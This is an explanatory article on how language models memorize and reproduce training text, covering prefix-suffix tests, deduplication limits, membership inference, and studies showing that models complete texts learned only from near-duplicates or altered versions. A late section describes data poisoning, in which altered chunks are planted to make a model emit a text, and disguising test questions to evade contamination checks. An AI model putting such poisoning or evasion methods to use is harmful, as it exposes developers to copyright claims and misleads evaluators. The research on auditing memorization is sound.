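# When AI models combine memorized fragments into outputs that were never in the training data

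## Memorization, extraction and the assumption of a single source

A large language model trains on a large body of text and sometimes reproduces parts of it. Privacy researchers worried about this before chatbots were common, because a model trained on medical records or private email might reveal them to a stranger, and copyright lawyers later became concerned too. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) report more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, a growing number of which concern what the models produce.

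Both fields have mostly studied the simplest case, in which an output repeats one training document word for word. In recombination, a model instead produces an output from several partial or altered exposures, none of which contains the whole output. The usual tools for finding leaked text are poorly suited to detecting it.

### From next-token prediction to the probability of a passage

A model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The rule for picking is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output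 each time, apart from small hardware effects. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" sometimes leads to "Potter" and sometimes to "Truman".

The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, each one computed with all the earlier tokens in view. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use this product as their basic measurement. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens:

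Pr(x₁, …, xₙ | p) = Pr(x₁ | p) × Pr(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | p, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Small differences in token probability compound quickly over a passage. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, sampling yields the whole passage about 60 percent of the time. At 0.6 per token, the figure drops to roughly 8 in a trillion. Greedy decoding would still reproduce that second passage every time, because a token with probability 0.6 is always the most likely choice. But it would miss a passage in which even one true token was the second most likely.

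### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a training passage if training on that passage made the model give it an unusually high probability. Extraction is the reproduction of a memorized passage in an output. Researchers can't look a text up inside a model, so they infer memorization from its outputs.

Two novels that Lemley and Cooper discuss show how unevenly a model can memorize its training data. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The text was a 99.2 percent match, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was also in the training data, but the same procedure produced only new prose in a similar style. That prose included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, though neither was in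 the prompt. Readers cannot tell from the output whether the names came from the novel or from reviews of it.

Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model didn't memorize it. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that the same Llama model assigned to *The Da Vinci Code* and to a later novel by the same author that postdates the training data. For 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, the probabilities were too high for ordinary predictability to explain, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

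### The prefix-suffix test

The standard test is recent. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2020) generated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They checked 1,800 samples they suspected were memorized and found that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. These details were public as contact information for a software project, but the model produced them in a different context.

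Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorization in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They split a passage from the training data in two, gave the model the first part (the prefix) and recorded whether greedy decoding produced the exact remainder (the suffix). For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the prompt is "My phone number is" and the test succeeds if the model outputs "555-6789". In their experiments, the suffix was always 50 tokens long.

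Later versions are less strict. Some sample from the model many times instead of decoding greedily, and others accept near misses. For example, the technical report for Google's Gemma 3 (cited in International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) counts a match as approximate if it is within 10 percent of the source in edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls 50 tokens the field's standard minimum length and equates it with roughly 37 words. The word count depends on the text. Fifty tokens averaged only 25 words in the dataset that Carlini and colleagues used, which mixes books and web pages with source code.

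A minimum length is needed because short matches can occur without memorization. Any fluent writer might produce "two cups on the table", Cooper's made-up example, and a prompt can also supply the matching words. Cooper and colleagues measured this problem with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. With 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia, the model completed 7.54 percent of training passages, but the same test also flagged about 1.8 percent of comparable passages from articles that postdate the training data, which the model cannot have memorized. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

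Because the test ignores matches below a minimum length, it would miss a model that joined three borrowed runs of 15 tokens each. Cooper allows that many short matches could together support a claim of memorization, provided researchers also run the same procedure on similar text the model never saw. Without that comparison, short matches are weak evidence. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which pooled every match of five or more words across 100 generations per book excerpt and reported coverage of up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper describes the result as a "scattered, out-of-order patchwork". Researchers had to use the book to pick out the pieces and put them in order, so the figure does not show that a model joined fragments into a text.

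Even when a model's output matches exactly one training document, that document may not be the source. The Stanford AI Lab describes a list of medical abbreviations that Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, completed word for word. The completed text occurs once in the training data, but a version of the model saved before training reached that document could already produce it.

### Members, duplicates and membership inference

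All of this assumes a way to decide whether a text was in the training data. The common method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that counts a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. The result depends heavily on n. If n is the full length of the text, only an exact copy counts, but if n is 3, almost every English sentence is a member. Developers checking for overlap between training data and test questions have chosen quite different values. Liu and colleagues list 8 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

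They also separate completion from extraction. A model completes a text when it produces the suffix from the prefix, for whatever reason. The completion is an extraction only if the text also counts as a member of the training data. The choice of n can therefore decide whether the same output counts as leaked training data. Cooper and colleagues instead count a text as a member if the training data contains a near-duplicate within a chosen distance of it.

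Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages from training data, matters because repetition is well established to increase memorization, although the size of the effect varies a lot. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that an open model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9 percent of generations when the source passage occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5 percent when it occurred ten times or more. However, only 26 prompts were in the second group. For another model, OLMo 3, the rate rose from 0.2 to 2.8 percent.

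*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced two tools for removing repeated text. One finds any run of at least 50 tokens that two documents share and deletes it from one of them. The other uses MinHash to estimate how many 5-token runs two documents have in common and discards near-copies. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, contained one 61-word sentence 61,036 times. Models trained on the deduplicated data emitted memorized text about ten times less often.

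These tools miss some repeated text, which matters for recombination. Exact matching misses pages that differ every few words, such as the two flight advertisements Lee and colleagues show, which are identical except for cities, countries and dates. MinHash catches such pages, but it compares whole documents, so it will tend to miss a passage that appears in altered form in two documents that otherwise have little in common.

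In membership inference, someone who cannot see the training data uses the model's behavior to guess whether a given text was in it. The attack gives each text a score, often based on the probability the model assigns to it, and researchers summarize the result as an AUC. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An AUC of 0.9 therefore does not mean that anyone recovered 90 percent of the texts, or even any of them.

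The attack's score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the model. On LibriSpeech, a set of speech recordings, the attack scored 0.938, but a classifier with no access to the model scored 0.998 from the acoustics alone, because the recordings in the training data sounded different from those outside it.

When researchers control for such differences, the scores on language models fall. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with a billion parameters, to run one of the strongest known attacks. Under typical training conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7. They also found no correlation between the attack's success on a text and extraction of that text, so a result from one method cannot replace a result from the other.

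### One output, one source

These methods share the assumption that each risky output has one source document, and that finding, counting or removing that document is enough to measure memorization. The prefix-suffix test checks the output against one true continuation. An early definition by Carlini and colleagues, "k-eidetic" memorization, counts the training documents that contain the exact string. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys several definitions, including counterfactual memorization, which measures how much a model's predictions change when a particular example is missing from training. If ten near-copies of the example remain in the training data, the change may be slight even though the model has memorized the text.

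The assumption of a single source is reasonable as a first approximation. For example, recombination isn't needed to explain where Llama's *Harry Potter* text came from. But Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, points out that a sequence his team recorded as occurring once might have had an almost identical version that appeared a million times elsewhere in the data, which they would not have counted.

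An invented sentence shows what can go wrong. Suppose a memoir contains this:

> Every Thursday after the clinic, Ilse Varga walked home by the canal and told the herons what the doctor had said.

**Altered copies.** The developers remove the memoir from the training data, but three websites carry the sentence, each with one mistake: "Tuesday" for Thursday, "river" for canal, "geese" for herons. For each of these words, the other two copies are correct. A model that blends the copies could give the correct sentence a higher probability than any of the faulty ones, although no document contains it. There is good evidence that altered copies strengthen a model's memory of a text. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token sequences in books and trained a model on them. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.90 when a sequence appeared ten times unchanged,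 0.87 when the repeats each had four tokens replaced, and 0.59 when it appeared only once. However, one of the ten was always the unaltered original, so the experiment doesn't show whether altered copies can replace a missing text.

Now suppose the memoir never existed. A novel contains "Every Thursday after the clinic", a poem contains "told the herons what the doctor had said", and a model produces the full sentence using both phrases. Each phrase is far shorter than the 50-token minimum, and there is no single document to find or remove. This is possible in principle because a model generating text token by token isn't restricted to one work. But it is very hard to demonstrate, because a fluent model might produce phrases this short without drawing on either source.

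**Inferred facts.** A model might be trained on both the memoir discussed earlier and the clinic's web page, which lists Thursday as the day for kidney patients. If someone asks about Ilse Varga's health, the model may answer that she has kidney disease. A search of the training data for that statement would find nothing, and neither text alone gives anyone a reason to delete it. The answer may be false (perhaps Varga worked at the clinic) and still harm her.

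Copyright protects original expression, such as the words of a poem, as workshop notes on The Laboratorium (2023) explain. A copy that isn't identical can still infringe if it is substantially similar. Privacy protects information about people, however it is worded. A test for verbatim copying doesn't exactly fit either one. It can miss a lightly reworded memoir or a new sentence about Varga's kidneys, and it also counts boilerplate that is neither expressive nor private. By Carlini's account, such boilerplate made up almost all of the memorized text his team extracted from ChatGPT.

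## How similar passages add up during training

During training, software adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that each token in a training text becomes slightly more probable after the tokens before it. Training on the three websites that misquote Ilse Varga's sentence would strengthen mostly the same predictions, because most of their words match. A model could therefore memorize a passage partly from inexact copies that a search for its exact wording would miss.

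### Ten versions of one passage

Shilov and colleagues came to this question through copyright traps, artificial passages that authors hide in their work to check later whether a company trained a model on it. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 identical repeats, which ordinary deduplication removes, so the researchers tested whether slightly different copies would also work.

They used Llama 2 7B to generate 100 reference passages of 100 tokens each. They made nine variants of each passage by replacing R randomly chosen tokens with plausible alternatives from RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks. They inserted each original and its nine variants at random points in a public-domain book, with a separate book for each set. Then they fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 100 books in a single pass.

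To test the model's memory, the researchers generated another 100 passages and kept them out of the books. The membership inference attack used the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. The researchers divided CroissantLLM's loss on each passage by Llama 2's loss on the same passage, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict. A low ratio suggested that the passage had been in the books.

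The AUC was 0.90 for ten identical copies. It fell only to 0.87 when 4 tokens were replaced in each variant, to 0.84 with 8 replaced, and to 0.68 with 32 replaced, almost a third of the passage. If the variants had contributed nothing to the model's memory of the original, the AUC would have been near 0.59, the value for a single copy.

### The exact-copy equivalent

AUC is awkward for comparing models, because larger models and faster learning rates raise it for every text. In the final version of the study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, converted it into a number of exact copies. They trained the same model repeatedly, with one identical copy of each passage, then two, and so on up to ten, and recorded the AUC each time. Next they trained it on one original plus nine near-duplicates and looked up how many identical copies would have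 given the same AUC, interpolating between whole numbers. If that number is ν and the passage appears in n versions altogether, each near-duplicate is worth

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

exact copies. The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because one version is always the unaltered original. In one run with 10 tokens replaced, the AUC matched that of 6.36 identical copies, so ρ was 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. A ρ of 1 means that a near-duplicate strengthens memory as much as an exact copy does, and 0 means that it adds nothing.

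These are the averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B, the study's main model:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Exact-copy equivalent (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

According to the abstract, a near-duplicate can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact copy, which is close to the value for a near-duplicate with five tokens replaced.

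The final version covers more model families than the first, but the models are not much larger. Besides GPT-Neo in three sizes, Shilov and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, none of which has more than about 3 billion parameters. The results were similar across models. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 for Gemma to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, and with half the tokens replaced, from 0.13 to 0.19. Three membership attacks also gave almost identical values. But all these models had finished their original training, and the researchers added the passages in a short extra round. Nobody has shown that the same values hold for a model a hundred times larger when the passages are part of its main training.

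### Converting near-duplicates into exact copies

Suppose a training set contains one exact copy of a 100-token passage. It also contains four near-duplicates with 5 tokens replaced, six with 20 replaced and ten with 50 replaced. Using the values for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

1 + (4 × 0.78) + (6 × 0.45) + (10 × 0.19) = 1 + 3.12 + 2.70 + 1.90 ≈ 8.7

A search for exact repeats would find only one copy of the passage, suggesting little risk. But the conversion suggests that the model would memorize it about as well as if it had appeared nearly nine times in the training data.

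This sum assumes that contributions add up, which the experiments did not test for mixtures. Each run used nine near-duplicates altered by the same amount, and ρ is their average contribution. Applying ρ to thousands of near-duplicates is even riskier, because AUC cannot rise above 1 and further copies eventually make no measurable difference. The sum also requires the exact copy it starts with. Other experiments address whether a model can complete a passage after every exact copy is gone.

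The result also counts "copies" by their effect on membership inference, not on extraction, which Shilov and colleagues measured separately. They gave models the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared the greedy continuation with the true one. Even after ten identical copies, GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for only 5 of 100 passages. On a scale where 1 means identical text, its continuations averaged 0.34 after ten identical copies and 0.11 after one. After one original and nine versions with 10 tokens replaced in each, the average was 0.20. Near-duplicates therefore make extraction easier, but models this small still don't reproduce most of the text.

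One result complicates the idea that altered copies correct each other's mistakes, as the three misquotations of Ilse Varga's sentence could. The value of ρ was similar whether all nine near-duplicates were changed at the same positions, where the correct word then appeared only once, or at varying positions, where most versions still had the correct word. This is probably because the attack scores the passage as a whole, so a model can do well by learning the unchanged words. A high ρ is therefore not evidence that the model has learned which version of a changed word is correct.

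### Inserted words, shuffled order and scattered pieces

Real copies differ in more than replaced words. A website may insert an advertisement in the middle of a paragraph, or an editor may move a sentence. Shilov and colleagues imitated insertions by cutting each passage into 20-token pieces and putting random tokens between them. A near-duplicate counted as 0.83 of an exact copy with one random token in each gap, and 0.70 with ten. Even with a random token after every token of the passage, it counted as 0.21 of an exact copy.

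For comparison, they scattered the 20-token pieces separately through the training data, so that the model would rarely see two of them together. This gave a ρ of 0.48. The gap between 0.48 and 0.83 is the best evidence in the study that a model links the parts of a passage across interruptions. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one, learns to ignore the inserted noise.

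Changing the order of tokens lowered ρ more. Reversing the relative order of 10 percent of token pairs cut ρ to about 0.53, and it declined slowly after that. When the researchers shuffled 10-token pieces until half of all token pairs were in the wrong order, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when 10-token pieces were scattered through the data. Keeping the pieces close together evidently helps, even when they are in the wrong order.

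The scattered pieces are the closest this research comes to testing whether a model joins separate fragments. However, all the pieces came from one passage, and the model was also trained on that passage intact, so the training data showed how they fit together. A ρ of 0.48 is also possible without the model connecting the pieces. If it has learned each 20-token piece separately, most tokens in the full passage become easier to predict, and the attack's score improves. These experiments show that versions and parts of one passage strengthen a model's memory of it, but not that a model combines a phrase from a novel with a phrase from a poem to produce a sentence that neither contains.

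### Shared wording and shared meaning

A near-duplicate shares most of the original's words and usually most of its meaning. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 tokens either with words that fit the context or with random ones. The fitting words gave a ρ of 0.65 and the random words 0.54. The difference is real but small, since using fitting words but replacing 15 tokens instead of 10 lowered ρ by a similar amount, to 0.52.

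They also asked three chat models to paraphrase each passage, which keeps the meaning but changes much of the wording. Paraphrases from Llama 3 8B were worth 0.13 of an exact copy, those from Mistral 7B 0.21 and those from GPT-4o 0.34. Paraphrases were worth more when the model kept more of the original wording. On average, GPT-4o's shared about 29 four-token runs with the original, Mistral's about 16 and Llama's about 8. Passages with 15 tokens replaced by random words, which can turn a passage into nonsense, were still worth more (0.43) than any of the paraphrases.

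Shared wording explains most of the pattern in these models, but meaning, or at least fluent phrasing, probably matters too. Passages with 25 random replacements shared about 33 four-token runs with the original, slightly more than GPT-4o's paraphrases did, yet their ρ was lower, at 0.29.

Paraphrases may matter more in larger models than they did in models of one or two billion parameters. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German. For each text they computed the gradient, which describes how training on that text would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, but they pointed increasingly in the same direction as models became more capable. This is compatible with the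 paraphrase experiment, because a model could learn the same facts from both texts without becoming more likely to repeat the wording of either.

This distinction affects how far the results apply to everyday privacy. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College London's announcement of the study, describes colleagues on a confidential project who each ask a chatbot for something different, such as a better email summary, rewritten slides or talking points. According to the announcement, a model could memorize the shared content even though every prompt would pass a deduplication filter. The scenario is plausible if the provider trains on its users' conversations, but the experiments support it only weakly, because separately written texts about one project are more like paraphrases than copies that differ in a few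 words. A contract that employees paste in repeatedly, with small revisions each time, is closer to what the researchers tested.

### How common near-duplicates are

Web text contains many near-duplicates, but the share varies by source. Lee and colleagues compared whole documents and classed as near-duplicates 3.0 percent of the pages in C4, 13.6 percent of the articles in the news collection RealNews, and only 0.4 percent of English Wikipedia. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on several sites.

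Those counts miss passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. For the first version of their paper, Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in The Pile, an open training collection. Almost 30 percent had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. About 10 percent had more such near-duplicates than exact copies. Both figures are underestimates, because the search covered only repeated passages.

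The final study used SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-copies of whole documents, which eliminated about half of the original data. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Within 50 edits, the total number of versions exceeded 25,000. The researchers scanned 5 percent of the collection and scaled up the counts.

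The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages and did not expect a random passage to have many near-duplicates. Still, more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times, so the sample represents a substantial amount of text. Not all near-duplicates raise privacy or copyright concerns. Their examples include Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a single template and software licenses with small formatting differences, but also nearly word-for-word excerpts from books.

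Training GPT-Neo 1.3B on these natural near-duplicates also strengthened memory. The value of ρ was 0.71 with up to 10 edits, 0.67 with 21 to 30, and 0.32 with 41 to 50. The value for 21 to 30 edits is well above the 0.40 for artificial passages with 25 replaced tokens, perhaps because real edits tend to fall close together and leave longer stretches intact.

Near-duplicates also make older research on repetition harder to interpret. If passages with many exact copies tend to have many near-duplicates too, a study that counts only exact copies will overestimate how much those copies contribute to memorization.

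### Why deduplication leaves them in place

Deduplication usually deletes shared runs of at least 50 tokens, but changing two tokens can be enough for a copy to escape it. If a copy of a 100-token passage differs only at tokens 34 and 67, the longest run it shares with the original is 33 tokens, so the rule deletes nothing. Based on the values for GPT-Neo, such a copy contributes between 0.78 and 0.90 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

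The position of the changes matters more than their number. In the first version of the experiment, which placed four changes at random, the longest shared run averaged 61 tokens, which the rule would usually catch. When Shilov and colleagues made one change in each quarter of the passage, the longest run fell to 41 tokens, while the AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

The researchers estimated that the 50-token rule would remove many of the closest near-duplicates in SlimPajama but leave about 2,500 per passage at a distance of 20 edits and about 6,000 at 30 edits. Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens would still leave thousands at distances between 20 and 50 edits, where each counts as at least 0.2 of an exact copy.

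Comparing whole documents does not solve the problem either. SlimPajama's makers measured the similarity of two documents by the 13-token runs they shared. Changing every tenth token leaves no such run, so the measured similarity between a passage and its altered copy is zero, although the copy counts for roughly 0.65 of an exact one. Edit distance tracks ρ much better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that uses MinHash to find candidate pairs of similar documents, then counts the token edits between them. But, like other MinHash methods, this process compares only entire documents.

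*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, goes further. After removing identical documents and near-copies, its developers searched for repeated passages and also deleted short unique fragments between them. This handles a template in which a name or date interrupts long identical stretches. But because the method starts from exact repeats, it finds little to remove when the changes are close together. The developers also split the collection into 32 parts and searched each separately for near-copies of documents, so near-copies in different parts were never compared.

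Stricter methods are possible, but they can take a lot of computing time. Shilov and colleagues needed 96 hours on 80 processors to find near-duplicates of just 300 passages in 5 percent of SlimPajama, and comparing every passage with every other would take far longer. Lowering the threshold for exact repeats takes less computing time, but it cuts more sentences out of the middle of documents and removes useful text along with the copies.

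## Completing a text that was never in the training data

Deleting a text from the training data may not stop a model from producing it if near-copies remain. The mosaic-memory experiments couldn't show this, because every group of near-duplicates also included the original. Liu and colleagues tested it directly by deleting texts that a model could complete and training a new model without them. They also trained models on altered versions of an article to see whether the models could complete the real one.

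### Deleting a text and training again

Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models, with about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these 50-token sequences and the largest 175,813.

They then removed the completed sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest and repeated the test. They did this with four different rules for removal. The weakest rule deleted a sequence only where it occurred in exactly the same form. The others slid a 50-token window across the data and deleted every window that had 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens in common with any of the sequences. These are the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters:

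| What the rule deleted | Share of all training tokens removed | Deleted sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

Exact deletion gave similar results at every size, with 48 percent for the smallest model and 40 to 41 percent for the others. These figures count only perfect completions. Allowing up to five wrong tokens raises the figure for the 1.6-billion-parameter model from 40 to 54 percent after exact deletion, but only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent under the 5-token rule.

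Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the same data after exact deletion. The completion rate stayed between 40 and 44 percent, but the completed sequences varied. A typical run completed about 62,000 sequences, and only about 34,000 were completed in all five. Chance evidently affects whether a model completes many of these sequences, so a developer who retrains once and finds that the model no longer completes a text can't be sure that another run would give the same result.

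A 25-token suffix is only half the usual minimum length, so the researchers repeated the test with 100-token sequences, each split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. After exact deletion, the new model still completed 43 percent of them. It completed 14 percent even after the researchers deleted everything that shared 50 consecutive tokens with a sequence, the threshold ordinary deduplication uses.

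The result for the 5-token rule is harder to interpret because the rule removed nearly a third of the collection. It removed that much because runs of five tokens are common and the rule compared the data with more than 150,000 sequences. Much of the removed text was presumably unrelated to the sequence it matched, and losing it may have weakened the model in general. But the 10-token rule removed only 1.6 percent of the tokens and still cut the completions from 40 to 2.6 percent, so most of the fall must come from losing text that partly overlapped with the deleted sequences.

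### What survives deletion

After exact deletion, many of the sequences the model can still complete are boilerplate, such as surname pages from a genealogy site, citations for study guides, and descriptions of garden plants in a fixed format. Others are famous texts, including a version of the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". The insertion is in the prompt, and the model can complete the rest from the ordinary wording, which exact deletion leaves in the training data.

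To find out where the completions came from, Liu and colleagues picked six survivors at random, two each from the exact, 20-token and 10-token rules. They searched the original training data for passages fewer than 20 edits away and found near-duplicates for all six. A passage from the Sixth Amendment, for example, survived because other pages quote it with a different introduction or slightly different punctuation. An advertisement for custom essays survived because it also appears with many other essay topics. The topic is already in the prompt, so the model only has to repeat it in the right place.

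Six sequences are a small sample from tens of thousands. The search also counted loose matches, since a passage 19 edits away from a 50-token sequence can differ from it in more than a third of its tokens. The falling rates in the table are better evidence that near-duplicates explain most of the completions.

The sequences that survive the 5-token rule are mostly patterns, such as alphabets, a times table, rows of hyphens, and weekdays with their dates. Liu and colleagues checked this in three ways. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on other data, and to a model they had trained on a separate part of their own collection. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each completion simply continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the deletion rule became stricter. The researchers acknowledge that none of these measures sharply separates memorization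 from generalization, but a completion that an unrelated model also produces can be explained without a memorized page.

A few of the surviving examples require more than continuing a pattern. One prompt lists the terms of George Washington and John Adams, and the model continues with Thomas Jefferson, 1801–1809, and James Madison, 1809–1817. The model can't work out those names and dates from the prompt, so it presumably learned them from pages with a different wording or layout.

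Liu and colleagues found no "creative generalization", meaning completions that go beyond reconstructing neighboring text or continuing a recognizable pattern. The list of presidents is probably the closest to an exception, since the model may have assembled it from several sources. But these are very widely published facts in an obvious order, so listing them is very different from assembling someone's article or private letter.

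### Training on altered versions

For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues mainly used three texts of about 250 tokens each: part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of Google's announcement of its quantum chip Willow. The texts were too recent to be in the training data of Google's Gemma 2 models and very unlikely to be in that of the Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers generated up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. Then they gave each model the first half of the original text and counted its continuation as a success if it was more than 90 percent similar to the second half, a looser standard than in the first experiment.

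They altered the texts in three main ways:

- **Overlapping chunks.** Each version kept one continuous stretch of the text and filled the rest with random tokens. Between them, the versions covered the whole text.
- **Replaced tokens.** Each version ran the full length of the text, but random tokens took the place of many of the real ones, at different positions each time.
- **Changed letter case.** Each version kept all the letters but switched many of them between upper and lower case. People can still read the result, but the software that divides text into tokens splits "tHis" differently from "This", so few runs of tokens match the original.

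Replacing tokens worked best. Even when every token had a 50 percent chance of being replaced with a random one, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, completed the text. This shows that, at least in fine-tuning, a model can recover the right words from copies that are all faulty, which the mosaic-memory experiments had left open.

This probably happens because about half of the versions contain the true token at any given position, while the rest contain various random ones, so no single wrong token is nearly as common. The three websites that misquote Ilse Varga's sentence are a small example of this. However, the errors in the experiment were independent, whereas websites often copy from one another. If most of them repeat the same misquotation, a model is more likely to learn the mistake than the original.

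Changing the letter case also generally worked, but this matters less because the models often wrote the continuation in altered case too, and the researchers ignored case when scoring it. A developer could also undo the disguise by converting everything to lower case before searching for overlaps. When Liu and colleagues combined changed case with replaced tokens, the success rate fell, especially for small models, though many of the larger ones still completed the text.

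Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reported on a conference poster for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren’t Explicitly Trained On* that successful models needed only about ten updates to their parameters. Each update used 32 altered versions, so a few hundred were enough.

Liu and colleagues conclude that someone can build such a dataset for any reasonable choice of n, so that the target never counts as a member. Replacing tokens at random doesn't quite achieve this when n is small. If each token has a 50% chance of being kept, a run of eight stays intact about one time in 256, so a thousand versions of a 250-token text would contain more than 900 such runs. A search for 8-token overlaps would find them easily, but a search for 50-token overlaps would almost certainly find nothing.

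### Why small chunks mostly failed

The chunks were this study's closest test of whether a model can join scattered fragments, and they were the least effective alteration. The models mostly failed with 25-token chunks, but some succeeded with 100-token chunks. Liu and colleagues show an example with 50-token chunks in which a model reproduced the second half of the Willow text almost word for word. The amount of overlap between chunks made little difference.

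The conditions favored success because all the chunks came from one text, each kept its original position, and fine-tuning used no other data. Fragments scattered across the web have none of these advantages. The chunks that worked were also long enough for a standard 50-token search to find, so the experiment gives no good evidence that a model can assemble a text from pieces too short for the usual tests to detect.

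The failures don't prove that models can't complete a text they have seen only in fragments. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to noise, because a version with one 25-token chunk is about 90 percent random. Across 2,000 versions, a model would see each true token about 200 times, compared with about 1,000 times when half the tokens are replaced. Versions with replaced tokens also show the model distant parts of the text together, which small chunks never do. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A fairer test would place the fragments in ordinary prose, where quotations normally appear, and give the model equal exposure to each true token under both methods.

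Larger models generally did better with the same alterations, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the most advanced models would be even better at reconstructing a text from altered versions. That is plausible, but the largest model they fine-tuned had only 9 billion parameters. The deletion experiment shows no similar trend in the share of sequences that survive. The number of surviving sequences roughly doubled, from about 37,000 for the smallest model to 72,000 for the largest, because larger models complete more sequences in the first place.

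### Planting a text on purpose

An outsider could try to exploit this by publishing altered pieces of a text where developers are likely to collect them. This is a form of data poisoning, or tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Liu and colleagues cite concurrent work, *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2024), which applies a similar chunking technique to copyrighted text to try to make a model generate it. If such an attack succeeded, a company could face a claim over a text that an ordinary search of its training data would not find.

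A dishonest developer could also use the method to train a model on disguised test questions and still report, truthfully, that its data shared no long n-grams with the test. Liu and colleagues therefore want developers to publish other measures of overlap as well. In both cases, somebody has the complete text and deliberately spreads altered pieces of it. These are security problems, and they are weak evidence of how often a model would assemble a text by accident.

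### Are near-copies members?

The definition of training set membership can matter in court. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes a writer who prompts a model with the first half of a published article and gets the second half word for word. The writer sues, and the developer hands over 10 trillion tokens of training data. Searching the data for strings from the article is practical, but it would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with errors. If the search finds nothing, the developer can argue that it never trained on the article.

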